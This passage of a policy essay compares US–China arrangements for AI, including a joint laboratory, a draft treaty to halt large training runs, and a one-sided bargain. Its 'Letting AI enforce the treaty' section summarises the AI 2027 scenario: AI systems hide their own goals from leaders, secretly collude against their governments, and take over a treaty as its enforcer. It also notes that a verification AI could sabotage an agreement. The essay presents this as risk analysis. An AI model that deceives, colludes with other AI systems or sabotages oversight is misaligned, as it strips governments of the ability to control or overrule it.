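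That rule would simplify the inspectors' job, but they would still have to search for hidden chips and secret research. A shared project would therefore need much of the same inspection as two national programmes. Inspectors would have fewer secrets to learn by accident, though, because each country would already know the other's best official methods.

The problem of who goes first would also return. Suppose the two countries moved their chips into the project in ten stages. If each contributed 23,100 chips at every stage, China would have none left at the end, while the United States would still have 848,000 for a national programme. If each contributed a tenth of its initial stock at every stage, the American national programme would remain more than four times as large as the Chinese one until the last stage. The United States could stop after the ninth stage, having learned most of what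 its partner knew. China might well see this as another hidden American veto.

### Stopping together

Two powers could also agree to stop developing a technology further and lead the effort to police it. Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, drafted such a treaty in November 2025. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would be the first members of a governing council and could later admit others. The council would oversee limits on its own members as well as on everyone else.

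The draft would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models. The limits would stay until researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in controlling AI and other conditions were met. One of those conditions might be a globally monitored development project, so a shared laboratory could come after the halt.

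The draft also restricts research on better training methods, because these reduce the calculations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 after three years. After six years, it would fit within the 16 chips that anyone may keep without monitoring. Inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to enforce this restriction.

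France and Japan would have less to complain about than under a condominium because the two leaders would face the same limits as they did, though the leaders would still have more say over the rules. Scher and his colleagues expect a bargain between the United States and China alone to hold only until the next closest country caught up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, and would allow members to disrupt a forbidden project as a last resort.

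The halt proposed in the draft agreement could end suddenly, as its drafters admit. Because countries would keep their chips, a government that broke the treaty might build superintelligence before others could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning to a decade or more, but it would also deprive people of useful AI. The agreement also mainly controls training, and its drafters accept that it would need more intrusive checks once existing AI could automate much of AI research.

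### Paying the leader to slow down

A bargain need not restrict both sides equally. Scher and Thiergart end their study of verification with a short story about a future in which an American company has built an AI that can do almost any remote job. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China fears that the Americans will use the system to develop superintelligence and threatens war. To prevent war, the United States lets China verify that American development is moving slowly. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

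China has few chips in this scenario, so most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. That avoids the quarrel over who should disclose secrets first, but American companies bear most of the burden. American leaders would accept this only if they believed the threat of war or feared their own technology.

Regular deliveries of older models might help keep the bargain going. Washington could stop them if China began a secret project, and China could renew its threat if the United States sped up. But each model would help China catch up, and China could give it to other countries. Once China had enough chips for a serious breakout, monitoring only the United States would no longer be enough. The bargain might last for a few years while one side was clearly ahead, but it would need new terms as the gap closed.

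### Letting AI enforce the treaty

The most worrying outcome is a treaty that only seems to work. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one, American and Chinese leaders come to depend on superhuman AI systems for advice, without knowing that both systems have goals of their own. The systems help negotiate peace and propose designing a joint successor to enforce it. The leaders think they have ended the arms race, but the new AI serves a compromise between the two older systems' goals and eventually kills nearly everyone.

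In the other ending, the American company slows down and builds an AI it can control, but the Chinese system still has its own aims and secretly makes a deal with the American AI at China's expense, with a treaty between the two governments as cover.

The scenario describes a risk that ordinary tests of stability would miss, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. An arrangement could prevent breakout and survive every political crisis even though the governments had lost control of it. Scher and Thiergart also warn that an AI used to verify an agreement might sabotage the agreement if that suited its goals. The holders could reduce this danger by having people count the chips and by using older, weaker AI for checks that people cannot do alone.

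A joint laboratory would also face this danger, because both countries would run versions of the same base model and a hidden flaw could affect their armed forces and inspectors at the same time. Two national programmes would at least produce different systems, though the scenario shows how those systems might cooperate. Goldstein and Salib may be right that an unhurried laboratory would make fewer mistakes, but each mistake could do more harm.

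### The designs compared

A shared laboratory protects better against breakout than two national programmes if the national laboratories close. If they stay open, the shared laboratory does little to reduce the incentive to race, and it gives each country a partner that could leave and take the model. The table applies the three tests of stability to each design.

| Design | Does it remove the gain from breakout? | Does it keep agents from outsiders? | Would it survive a crisis over something else? |
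|---|---|---|---|
| Two national programmes | Doubtful. Secret research could bring a lasting lead, and inspectors might miss a small project. | Weak. Each holder has allies and customers it wants to supply. | Fair. Inspections might stop, but each side would still have its own agents. |
| Joint laboratory, national ones open | Doubtful. Either partner could secretly improve on the shared model. | Weak. Other companies could go on selling and publishing models. | Poor. Each partner could take the model and return to a national programme. |
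| Joint laboratory, national ones closed | Fair to good. Any large project elsewhere would be a clear breach, if inspectors found it. | Fair. There would be fewer developers to control, but either partner could pass on its copy. | Poor. Both would leave with the same model and start to race. |
| Joint halt (November 2025 draft) | Fair at first. Large training runs are easier to find than research on better methods. | Fair for new models, if every country joins. Existing ones stay in use. | Poor. Both sides would still have the chips to restart quickly. |
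| One-sided bargain | Fair while the United States is far ahead. It weakens as China gains chips. | Weak. China could pass on older models, and other countries are not bound. | Poor. It depends on a threat of war and on continued payments. |
| *AI 2027* treaty | Good on paper. One AI enforces the peace on both sides. | Good on paper. No outsider has an AI that can match it. | Good on paper. The AI could keep the peace, but the governments might be unable to overrule it. |
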